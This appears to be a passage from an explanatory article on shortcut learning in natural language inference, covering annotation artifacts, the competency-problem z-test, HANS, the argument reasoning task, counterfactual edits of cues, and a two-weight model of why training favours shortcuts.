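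The 261 contradicting pairs are too rare to noticeably affect a benchmark score, and they are weak evidence against the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care". A model can keep the overlap rule and handle these by adding a second crude rule that answers contradiction whenever only the premise has a negation. That leaves 128 pairs, or about one in 3,000 training pairs, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". Labeling these correctly requires attention to who does what to whom. Because MNLI covers several genres, McCoy and colleagues suspect that such pairs are rare because of crowdsourcing in general, not because of any one type of text.

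Besides particular words, position and style can be cues, according to a survey by Du and colleagues. If the answer is always in, say, the first sentence of the training passages, a question-answering model can learn to look there instead of learning what would answer the question. An example of a style cue comes from a task in which a model picks the right ending for a short story. Gururangan and colleagues recount that models trained on the endings alone reached state-of-the-art results, so the right and wrong endings evidently differed in ways unrelated to the plot.

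### Should a single word predict the label at all?

Researchers have disagreed about whether to count "not" as an artifact. So far the term has covered both "cat" and "not", but "not" changes what a sentence means, so we would expect it to have some connection with contradiction.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, took the strictest position. They argued that in a language-understanding task no single word should carry any information about the label, because the rest of the sentence can always change what the word contributes. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but it can also appear in a sarcastic one or after "not", and a competent reader doesn't decide on the strength of one word. They call a task a *competency problem* if, for every single feature, all labels are equally likely given that feature. With three labels, this means

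p(label | word) = 1/3 for every word and every label

This gives a null hypothesis that anyone can test on a dataset. If a word occurs n times, a fraction p̂ of them with some label, and p₀ is the fraction expected under the null hypothesis, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

The denominator is how far p̂ typically falls from p₀ by chance, so z is the word's distance from a fair distribution in multiples of that amount.

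In a portion of SNLI for which a later study published counts, "sleeping" occurs in 1,747 hypotheses, and 84% of them are contradictions. With p₀ = 1/3, the denominator is √(0.222/1,747) = 0.0113, and z = (0.84 − 0.333)/0.0113, or about 45. "Nobody" points to contradiction more strongly (93%), but it occurs only 592 times, so its z is lower, at about 31. PMI ranks "nobody" above "sleeping" because it does not account for how much evidence there is for each word.

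When thousands of words are tested, some will have a high z by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their 1% significance level by the 28,000 words in the SNLI vocabulary, which raises the threshold to a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times must then have the same label in about 57% of cases to count as an artifact. A word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 35.7%, slightly more than the one third expected by chance. Many more words qualify than a PMI ranking would suggest, including common ones such as "for" and "to", which have the highest z for the neutral label because annotators wrote neutral sentences by adding a purpose.

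To test whether such slight preferences affect a model, the researchers fed single words to a version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, that was fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. NLI models aren't used on single words in practice, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

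They also modelled how the bias arises. Imagine a task with two labels, and a person who draws examples from a fair source but throws away some of those that pair "amazing" with a negative label. Let r be the probability of throwing one away. Out of 200 examples with "amazing", 100 of them negative, 100 positive and 100(1 − r) negative ones remain, so the share of positives is

100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

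With r = 0.1 this is 52.6%. After 1,000 occurrences of the word, z is only 1.7, which is consistent with chance, but after 10,000 it is 5.3. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the bias unchanged and makes it easier for both a statistician and a model to detect. Hiring more people helps only if their biases differ, and SNLI's 2,500 workers may have shared biases because they all read the same instructions.

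### Objections to the strict definition

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that words can predict labels without any bias in how people collected the data. In his toy example, 40% of restaurant reviews praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review 80% of the time. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review doesn't change its sentiment. The correlation is therefore spurious in the ordinary sense, and it won't hold among people who prefer sushi.

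"Delicious" also predicts a positive review, but because of what it means. Replacing it with "greasy" usually flips the sentiment. Gardner and colleagues want no single word to predict the label. For that to hold, people who enjoyed their meal would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was great". People don't write that way, and it is hard to call that a bias. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word in a realistic dataset will fail this test, and that picking out the correlations that matter requires knowledge of the task.

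Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two properties of a feature. Its *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the feature would change an example's label. Its *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. The name of a film's director scores low on both, since it has no bearing on whether a review is favourable. Negation, one of the best-known NLI cues, has a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. For example, if the premise describes a sum that compounds over time and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow", the label is contradiction, but a reader who sees a blank in place of "not" can't tell what the label should be.

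Word overlap is also useful evidence about the label. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" or "paid" with "liked" in the hypothesis usually removes the entailment. A model that ignored "not" or shared words would therefore be worse at NLI, but a model may rely on these cues and ignore everything else that affects the label.

This is a good objection to treating the word itself as spurious, but how often the word appears with a label can still be an artifact. Joshi and colleagues themselves note that part of the link between negation and contradiction comes from workers who negated the premise to get a contradiction quickly. That part is an artifact in the sense used here, because a different way of collecting pairs would change it without changing what "not" means. Eisenstein similarly observes that frequencies tend to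 vary between kinds of text, while the meanings of words are fairly stable. The z-test can't separate associations that come from a word's meaning from those that come from how the pairs were collected. It works well for finding candidates, but someone then has to judge which of them would fail on other data.

It is also doubtful that anyone could build a dataset that passes. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set satisfies the strict definition. A model can still label all four phrases correctly by memorising the word pairs. It will then label "not very good" as positive because the phrase contains "very good".

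Balancing pairs of words as well soon destroys what the model is supposed to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with a function of two binary inputs that outputs 1 only when exactly one input is 1. Neither input alone predicts the output, but together they determine it. Balancing the pairs means adding a copy of every example with the opposite output, which leaves nothing to learn. Likewise, a text dataset contains no usable signal if every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, is balanced.

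Removing the examples that contain a shortcut has a similar drawback. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting all the contradictions containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, making it a cue for those labels instead. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove the harmful cues and keep the rest. They accept that balancing can remove some harmful cues and argue only against the hope of removing them all.

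They also doubt that a model should lose every such correlation. People expect an elephant to be taller than a zebra unless a text describes an exception, and readers need such defaults because writers leave so much out. It is less clear that this argument justifies the cues in SNLI. Unlike the expectation about elephants, which is useful in most texts, the link between "cat" and contradiction is useful only in a dataset based on photos of dogs.

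### Are examples written by language models cleaner?

Since hurried workers cause much of the trouble, one possible remedy is to have language models write the hypotheses instead. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave several models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, including the example with the two dogs. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training premises, which produced 133,629 training pairs per model. The researchers then trained two kinds of hypothesis-only classifier on each dataset, BERT and Naive Bayes, which combines the label frequencies of individual words. They also checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand to see whether they agreed with the labels.

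| Writer of the hypotheses | Naive Bayes, hypothesis only | BERT, hypothesis only | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 64% | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7b | 80% | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70b | 85% | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% | 94.3% |

(They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.)

Machine-written data are far easier to solve without the premise than crowd-written data. GPT-4's labels were about as accurate as the crowd's, so checking its pairs one by one would not have revealed the problem, which appears only across the whole collection. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those in its training set. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" equally often.

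The models' hypotheses have few words in common with the human ones for the same premise and label, so the models did not simply reproduce SNLI from memory. But their hypotheses do seem to contain the same patterns. BERT trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on other human hypotheses. BERT trained on GPT-4's hypotheses scored only 65% on the human ones. One explanation is that GPT-4 relies on a few of the crowd workers' word choices, such as "outdoors" for entailment and "sleeping" for contradiction, and uses them much more consistently. A dataset generated by one model lacks the variety that comes from 2,500 people with different writing habits.

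Some of the words that predict a label come from the instructions. "There" predicts entailment in GPT-4's data, "catch" predicts a neutral hypothesis in Llama's, and "couch" predicts a contradiction in Mistral's. All three words appear in the example about the dogs. This fits the suspicion that the same example primed the human workers, although language models are known to copy from their prompts anyway. The models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak did not filter the models' output. A newer model, or a different prompt for each batch of premises, might produce more varied hypotheses.

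## How do we know that shortcuts cause the drop?

When a model scores 84% on MNLI and 55% on a challenge set, several explanations fit equally well. The challenge items may be harder. Their wording may be unlike anything in the training data, or some of their labels may be wrong. The model may also lack an ability that MNLI rarely requires, such as tracking who did what to whom, and may be guessing on pairs that depend on it.

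Each possible cause of the drop should produce a different pattern of errors. If the sentence pairs are hard or oddly worded, accuracy should fall both on examples where the shortcut gives the right answer and on examples where it gives the wrong one. If the labels are wrong, careful human readers should disagree with them. If the model is guessing, it should score near chance. If it is following a shortcut, it should be almost perfect on the first kind of example and far below chance on the second, so a useful test set needs both kinds.

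### How HANS works

McCoy and colleagues designed HANS around the three nested overlap rules that MNLI's training data support in about nine cases out of ten.

| Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Agreeing pair | Conflicting pair | BERT, agreeing | BERT, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made up entirely of words from the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." / "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctors." | 95% | 16% |
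| an unbroken stretch of the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." / "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." / "The lawyer danced." | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted." / "The judges shouted." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." / "The actor slept." | 98% | 16% |

The researchers wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They filled each of the 30 templates with words in 1,000 different ways, which produced 30,000 pairs. They excluded the narrower cases from the broader groups, so no hypothesis in the first row of the table is an unbroken stretch of its premise.

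McCoy and colleagues used two controls to reduce the effect of word choice. They chose a vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject for every verb, and a plausible object for every verb that takes one. Otherwise, a model given "The student read the book" could reject the hypothesis "The book read the student" just because books don't read. They also limited verbs like "believe" to those that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each relevant construction. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model trained only on examples where "believe" takes a noun as its object could hardly have learned that.

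BERT's scores average 97.3% on the agreeing groups and 12% on the conflicting ones. Half of the pairs agree with the rule, so r is 0.5 and the equation for mixed test sets gives

accuracy = 0.5 × 97.3 + 0.5 × 12.0 = 54.7%

BERT's overall score of 55% is close to the 53.8% that Tu and colleagues quote for the same experiment. Although 55% is near chance, BERT was not guessing at random. HANS counts both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment, so a model that picked one of the three labels at random would get two-thirds of the conflicting pairs right, while BERT gets an eighth. Merging the labels after training did not cause BERT's low score on these pairs either. When McCoy and colleagues merged them before training, BERT scored 4%, 2% and 20% on the three conflicting groups.

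### Are the pairs too hard, or the labels wrong?

McCoy and colleagues gave HANS pairs to 200 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker judged 57 pairs and answered ten control questions, such as whether a sentence entails itself. The researchers excluded the 105 workers who got a control question wrong. The remaining 95 scored 76% on the HANS pairs, and three linguists who had never heard of HANS scored 97%.

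The linguists' score shows that few of the labels can be wrong and that a careful reader can solve nearly all of the pairs. The workers took about nine seconds per pair, and their score shows that the pairs are harder than MNLI for people in a hurry. Some of the sentences are known to mislead people. In an earlier psychology experiment, participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then answered yes when asked whether Jerry had played the violin. But the workers' errors fell almost evenly on the two labels, so this kind of difficulty can't produce a split of 97% against 12%.

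MNLI itself contains some wrong labels. In a study of a hundred fine-tuning runs, McCoy and colleagues found that every run got the same 526 of the 9,815 development examples wrong. In one example, the premise is that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds are empty, and the hypothesis adds "said the report". The official label is entailment, although there is no report in the premise. Mistakes like this lower BERT's in-distribution score, which makes the gap between that score and its HANS score smaller than it would otherwise be.

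Some of the same 526 examples have high word overlap but a label other than entailment. In one, a character leaves a horse called Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis switches the two horses. A person wrote that pair for MNLI without a template, and all hundred runs still failed on it.

### Does BERT lack the ability?

BERT scored 0% on the subject-object swaps in the original HANS experiment, so it may be unable to tell a subject from an object.

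McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that BERT lacks the information about sentence structure that it needs. An earlier study had found that the same pre-trained BERT was good at picking the verb form that agrees with a sentence's subject, which requires finding the subject. Fine-tuning on MNLI, which is tiny compared with the pre-training corpus, probably doesn't erase that ability. The hundred runs support this view, since a few got as many as 66% of the swapped pairs right after training on the same data as the rest. BERT seems to have the information but not use it, because almost no MNLI examples require it.

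A more direct test is to change the training data and keep the network the same. The researchers generated 30,000 new pairs from the same 30 templates, none of them identical to a pair in HANS, and added them to MNLI, which made the training set about 8% larger. BERT then scored 100% on all six groups, and its accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

The Decomposable Attention model, which was also tested, shows how a model performs when it lacks a necessary ability. It ignores word order, so "The actor paid the judge" and "The judge paid the actor" are the same input to it. After the same retraining, it still got only 26% of the conflicting word-overlap pairs right.

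BERT might of course have memorised the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues ran the retraining five more times, each time leaving six of the thirty constructions out of the extra data and testing on those six. Here are some of BERT's results:

| Construction left out of the extra data | Correct label | Trained on MNLI only | Trained on MNLI and other HANS-like pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist." / "The artist mentioned the senators." | non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
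| "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker.", with its last five words as the hypothesis | non-entailment | 22% | 98% |
| "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor.", with its last five words as the hypothesis | non-entailment | 1% | 93% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers." / "The senators helped the managers." | non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists." / "The presidents saw the tourists." | non-entailment | 39% | 8% |
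| "The authors were supported by the tourists." / "The tourists supported the authors." | entailment | 100% | 0% |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors." / "The banker ran." | entailment | 100% | 3% |

In the first row, BERT went from getting every swapped pair wrong to getting every one right, even though the extra data contained no swapped pairs. It must already have had the information it needed to tell subjects from objects, and seeing other cases where the overlap rule fails was enough to make it use that information.

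The last rows show the opposite. When the researchers left out the entailed passives, the extra data still contained passives correctly labeled "non-entailment". McCoy and colleagues suspect that BERT learned to answer "non-entailment" for any passive premise, which is another shortcut. The failure with "because" looks different, since the researchers had also left out the matching pairs with "unless" and "if", in which the clause after the conjunction does not follow. BERT answered "non-entailment" for nearly all pairs of both kinds.

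After training on extra data that excluded the construction being tested, BERT's average accuracy on the fifteen conflicting constructions rose from 12% to 56%. On the fifteen agreeing constructions, it fell from 98% to 73%. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy rose from 55% to 64%. The extra data made BERT rely less on the overlap rule, but only partly taught it a better one.

The researchers also used another team's test set, which has comparative sentences, different vocabulary and odd content, such as an arrogant cat that is no nastier than a dog with glasses. On short pairs where the overlap rule fails, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73%. On long pairs, it raised accuracy only from 26% to 33%, possibly because most HANS sentences are short.

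### A task where cues explain the whole score

HANS reverses a cue, so a model that depends on the cue falls below chance. Another test makes the cue useless and measures the accuracy that remains. Niven and Kao (2019) did this with a dataset of everyday arguments in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*.

Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that links a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is "Other search engines do not redirect to Google". The wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google", which would make the reason support the opposite claim.

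The task needs world knowledge that the dataset doesn't supply, and the dataset has only 1,210 training items. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, concluded that nobody could solve the task just by looking at words and phrases. Yet BERT-Large, a version of BERT about three times the size of BERT-base, reached 77% accuracy in the best of 20 runs. Guessing gives 50%, and untrained people score 80%. The median across the runs was 71%, and in five of them the model failed to learn anything.

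Niven and Kao first looked for cues in the warrants, and the strongest single cue was "not". When only one of the two warrants contains "not", that warrant is correct 61% of the time in the whole dataset but only 52% of the time in the test set, so "not" alone contributes almost nothing to a score of 77%. Other words and word pairs, such as "is", "do" and "will not", also carry some information.

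Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone. Without a claim or a reason there is no argument to complete, but BERT still reached 71% in its best run. With reasons and warrants it reached 75%, and with claims and warrants 73%. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71% to get 77%, which they take to account for BERT's whole performance. This addition is unreliable because the best scores come from different runs, and the medians fell when input was added, from 67% for warrants alone to 57% with reasons and 50% with claims, because many of those runs failed. The experiment shows that the warrants contain enough cues for a score of about 70%, but not that the model with the full input got its answers from them.

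Their last experiment is much better evidence. For every item, they added a copy with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. For "Google is a harmful monopoly", the right choice is "All other search engines redirect to Google". Each pair of warrants now occurs twice with opposite answers, so a model that looks only at the warrants must get exactly one of the two items right, whatever cues it learned. Trained on the original data and tested on this balanced set, BERT averaged 50.4%, and its best run reached 53.3%.

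Niven and Kao called this set "adversarial". Benjamin Heinzerling objected to the word in *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, an article in the online AI magazine The Gradient. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its handler's body language.) He argued that adversarial examples mislead a model, whereas these only stop the cues from helping. This difference explains why BERT scores at chance on this set but far below chance on the conflicting half of HANS, where the shortcuts lead to wrong answers.

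The two experiments also suggest different things about BERT's ability. BERT could do much better on HANS once its training data included examples where the shortcut failed. On the argument task, its accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the cues were removed, so the shortcut had accounted for all of its apparent skill. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension", which is fair for this model trained on 1,210 items. Adding the negated items to the training data raised accuracy above chance, but they attribute this to further cues in combinations of claims and warrants.

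### Why a suspicious word is weak evidence

Most studies of shortcuts start from a correlation between a word and a label, but such a correlation does not show that a model relies on it. The hundred BERT runs relied to different degrees on the same correlations in the data. Partial-input baselines have a related weakness. A model trained on hypotheses alone has to use the cues in them, but a model that is also given the premise may not rely on those cues.

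Researchers have therefore tried to look at the trained model itself with attribution methods, which give each input word a score for its contribution to the output. Du and colleagues describe in their survey how one of these methods, Integrated Gradients, gave high scores to negation and function words in NLI hypotheses. The method compares the actual input x with an empty baseline input x′, for instance a row of blanks. If F is the model's probability for a label, the score of input component i is

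score_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

The integral averages how sensitive F is to component i as the input changes in small steps from the blank input to the real one. A word is a vector with many components, so its score is the sum of its components' scores. The word scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in the probability.

A high score for a word doesn't prove that the model uses it as a shortcut. One MNLI pair has the premise "You outwitted me" and the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me". "Never" will get a high score whether the model has learned "never means contradiction" or uses the meaning of both sentences, because "never" is what makes them contradict each other. Overlap is even harder to detect this way because it is a relation between two sentences, and scores for individual words can only spread it over all the words they share.

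The survey also reports that models pre-trained on sentences with their words shuffled still did well on the usual benchmarks after fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the benchmarks hardly require word order, but it doesn't show which rule an ordinary BERT follows instead.

HANS tests the trained model's behaviour, but its scores alone don't show that the model relies on overlap, because all 30,000 of its pairs fit the overlap rule. A model that answered "entailment" for any short, stilted sentence about senators and lawyers would get the same scores without using overlap. Ruling this out requires removing the overlap while keeping the correct answer the same. An earlier study did this crudely by adding "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which lowers the overlap without changing the label, and it also found signs of an overlap rule.

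### Editing the cue out

A counterfactual edit removes the suspected cue from an example without changing the correct label. For example, "You have never outwitted me" could become "You failed to outwit me". If the model's probability for "contradiction" then drops, the model was relying on "never", and if the probability doesn't change, it didn't need the word.

In *UNMASK* (August 2026), Ravuru and Srivastava automated the search for cues as well as the edits. They tested the method on BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a model with the same design as BERT but a modified pre-training procedure.

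First, Ravuru and Srivastava gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, 5,000 MNLI pairs in small batches, without their labels, and had it propose surface patterns. Each pattern was a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair, for example whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations. This produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed. A program then tested whether each one predicts a label, first on 70% of the pairs and again on the remaining 30%. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten patterns with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.

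The next step screens each pattern on real examples where it is present but points to the wrong label. A pattern moves on to the editing stage if a model predicts the pattern's label more often on these examples than on examples without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both models. This still doesn't prove that the patterns cause these predictions, because the examples containing a pattern may have something else in common.

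For the edits, GPT-4o rewrites pairs that contain the pattern and have the label it predicts. The Python code checks that the pattern is gone. Another language model, Qwen3-32B from Alibaba, labels the new pair without being told the intended label, and if the two differ GPT-4o has to try again. For each accepted edit, the researchers compute

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

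A pattern counts as used if the average drop is more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Edited examples | Mean Δp in points | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
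| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
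| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

(The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent, so 1 means no connection.)

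By this test, BERT uses nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa uses six, with the same results in all three training runs of each model. The three overlap patterns have some of the largest effects. Unlike HANS, this test changes the overlap while the correct label is supposed to stay the same, and it uses ordinary MNLI pairs rather than template sentences.

The last row is weak evidence that a model can ignore a strong correlation in its data, though Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof. Its average drop, 7.4 points, is about as large as the one for negation words, which passed the test. It failed because only 27 edited examples were available, and by their own calculation a test that small would detect an effect of this size only about a third of the time. The conclusion that RoBERTa ignores three of the patterns is also somewhat uncertain, because one of them ("no" or "none" in the hypothesis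 after a premise with "there" or "is") is a special case of the negation pattern, which RoBERTa does use.

### How far can the edits be trusted?

The test depends on the edits removing the pattern and nothing else. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and judged that 45 had kept their label. The other five had drifted towards neutral, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". On a more lenient reading, all 50 had kept their label. If the correct label really changed in a tenth of the edits, a flawless model would lower its probability for the old label in those cases, and the average could fall by up to 10 points without any shortcut. Four of BERT's nine confirmed effects are smaller than 10 points.

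To reduce the word overlap in an entailed pair to two shared words or fewer, GPT-4o has to paraphrase much of the wording, and a paraphrase is harder to recognise than a repeated word. Part of the 15-point drop may therefore come from the harder inference. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold everything else fixed. They also removed several patterns at once when a pair contained more than one, so each Δp is an upper limit on what that pattern contributes by itself.

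Other errors may make the test understate how far BERT relies on negation. In the printed example, the hypothesis is that temples in Nepal can't take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edit changes "no one knows" to "is unknown" and puts "cannot" in the main clause. "Cannot" isn't on the program's list of negation words, so the check treats the negation as removed. If BERT treats "cannot" much like "not", the cue is still there and the measured drop is too small.

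Because language models write and judge the edits, a full run on MNLI costs under $10, but errors that both models share will go unnoticed. The researchers chose models from different companies to reduce this risk. On a set of 1,350 pairs that human annotators often disagree about, Qwen's judgments matched the majority view 80% of the time. Most of the edits are easier to judge than those pairs, and the human review suggests an accuracy of 90% or better, though only one person did the review.

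Results on film reviews help with one of these worries. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the same procedure to two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, and found ten patterns in each, nearly all of them lists of words like "excellent" or "awful". These patterns predict the label better than most of the MNLI patterns do. Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and BERT used none of them by the criteria above. Its probabilities moved by an average of 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

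BERT may still use the word "excellent". An edit that removes it but keeps the review favourable has to leave other praise in place, and BERT evidently detects that praise. The result does show that a rewrite by GPT-4o doesn't automatically make BERT less confident. The control is limited because it comes from one training run, and because dropping an adjective from a long review is a much smaller change than rewording a sentence until it shares almost no words with its premise.

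### How much of the gap do shortcuts explain?

On HANS, BERT mislabels 45.3% of all pairs, and conflicting pairs account for 44 of those 45.3 points. This means that 97% of the errors are in the direction of the overlap rule. It doesn't mean that the rule explains 97% of the accuracy gap, because a BERT that guessed instead of using the rule would still score only about 50%. The share of the gap that shortcuts explain depends on how well BERT would do if it had learned something other than the rule, which we can estimate in a few ways.

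BERT's accuracy drops 29.4 points, from 84.1% on MNLI to 54.7% on HANS. Crowd workers also scored 16 points lower on HANS than on MNLI, without favouring either label. If the HANS sentences are harder for BERT by the same amount, the shortcut accounts for the other 13.4 points, a little under half of the drop. The linguists' score of 97% suggests that the sentences needn't be any harder for a competent reader, in which case the shortcut could account for the entire drop.

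The retraining experiments give a similar range. Retraining BERT with each construction left out in turn raised accuracy by about 9.5 points, a third of the gap, while retraining with all thirty included closed the gap. The lower figure is probably an underestimate, because the extra data introduced new shortcuts, such as the one for passives, that lowered BERT's accuracy on the agreeing pairs. The upper figure is too high because training on the templates also familiarizes BERT with their strange wording. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT to rely less on the patterns they had found, its accuracy on HANS rose by up to 12.6 points, about two-fifths of the gap in their runs.

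Shortcuts therefore explain at least a third of the loss on HANS and quite possibly most of it. On the argument task, where balancing the cues reduced BERT's accuracy to chance, shortcuts explain close to 100% of the loss. The UNMASK effects can't be converted into a share of the loss because they measure changes in probability on MNLI pairs, not lost accuracy on a different test set.

The share of the drop that shortcuts cause surely varies between the other challenge sets too. On PAWS-QQP, BERT scores within seven points of a program that always follows the overlap rule. On symmetric FEVER, it scores well above a program that ignores the evidence, so more of the drop there must have other causes.

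## Why does training settle on the shortcut?

Pre-trained BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, but after fine-tuning on MNLI it mostly ignores the difference between subject and object. A model that kept track of subjects and objects could reach a slightly lower training error, because it could correctly classify more of the pairs that contradict the overlap rule without losing accuracy elsewhere. Fine-tuning still tends to arrive at the overlap rule, even though it is designed only to lower the training error.

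Part of the explanation already shows up in a model with two weights.

### A model with two weights

Suppose every example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two features. The shortcut feature s has size 1, and its sign matches the label in 90% of examples, about as often as the overlap rule is right in MNLI. The meaning feature m has size 0.2, and its sign always matches the label. Its small size represents information that the model has but that is faint compared with the cue. Logistic regression adds the features up into a score,

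f = w_s × s + w_m × m

and predicts the sign of f. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−yf)), which is the two-label version of the error that fine-tuning minimises.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would lower the average loss. The pull of a single example on a weight is its feature value times y/(1 + e^(yf)). The fraction 1/(1 + e^(yf)) is 0.5 when the score is zero and shrinks towards 0 as the model becomes confident in the right answer. With both weights at zero, the average pulls are

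shortcut: 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40

meaning: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

After one step of size 1, the weights are 0.40 and 0.10. The shortcut now adds 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 to the size of the score, and the meaning feature adds 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the shortcut counts 20 times as much. The size of a feature affects both how fast its weight grows and how much that weight adds to the score.

On a conflicting example, the two parts have opposite signs and the shortcut determines the answer, so the model gets every conflicting example wrong. Without the shortcut, the model would classify every example correctly after the same first step, because any positive w_m is enough.

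Here is what happens if training continues with steps of size 1:

| Steps | Shortcut's part of the score | Meaning's part of the score | Loss, agreeing | Loss, conflicting | Conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | undecided |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.90 | all wrong |
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.72 | all wrong |
| 100 | 1.75 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 1.35 | all wrong |
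| 250 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 0.69 | tipping over |
| 1,000 | 1.17 | 2.97 | 0.02 | 0.15 | all right |

The meaning feature takes over only after about 250 steps. By step 10, the shortcut has cut the loss on agreeing examples, which make up 90% of the data, from 0.69 to 0.16. The model could have learned the meaning feature from these examples just as well as from the conflicting ones, but once it gets them right, it has little left to learn from them. The pull on w_m therefore falls from 0.10 at the start to 0.04 after ten steps and 0.03 after a hundred. With no shortcut in the data, the meaning feature would have reached 1.43 in about 115 steps.

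Accuracy on data with the same mix stays at 90% from the first step until about the 250th, so someone who watched only that number would probably stop training too early.

The delay depends heavily on how rare the conflicting examples are. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, the meaning feature needs roughly 4,000 steps to take over. Halving its size to 0.1 raises the 250 steps to about 1,000. (These counts say nothing about how many steps BERT would need, since it has 110 million weights and nobody knows the "size" of its features.)

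### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Real networks can do worse than this model and ignore the harder feature entirely. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to measure this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In one of them, each example is a point with 50 coordinates, any one of which is enough to predict the label perfectly. On the first coordinate, one cut-off separates the two labels. On each of the other 49, the labels alternate across five bands, so a classifier needs four cut-offs. The researchers call a feature simpler if its decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces, so the first coordinate is the simplest.

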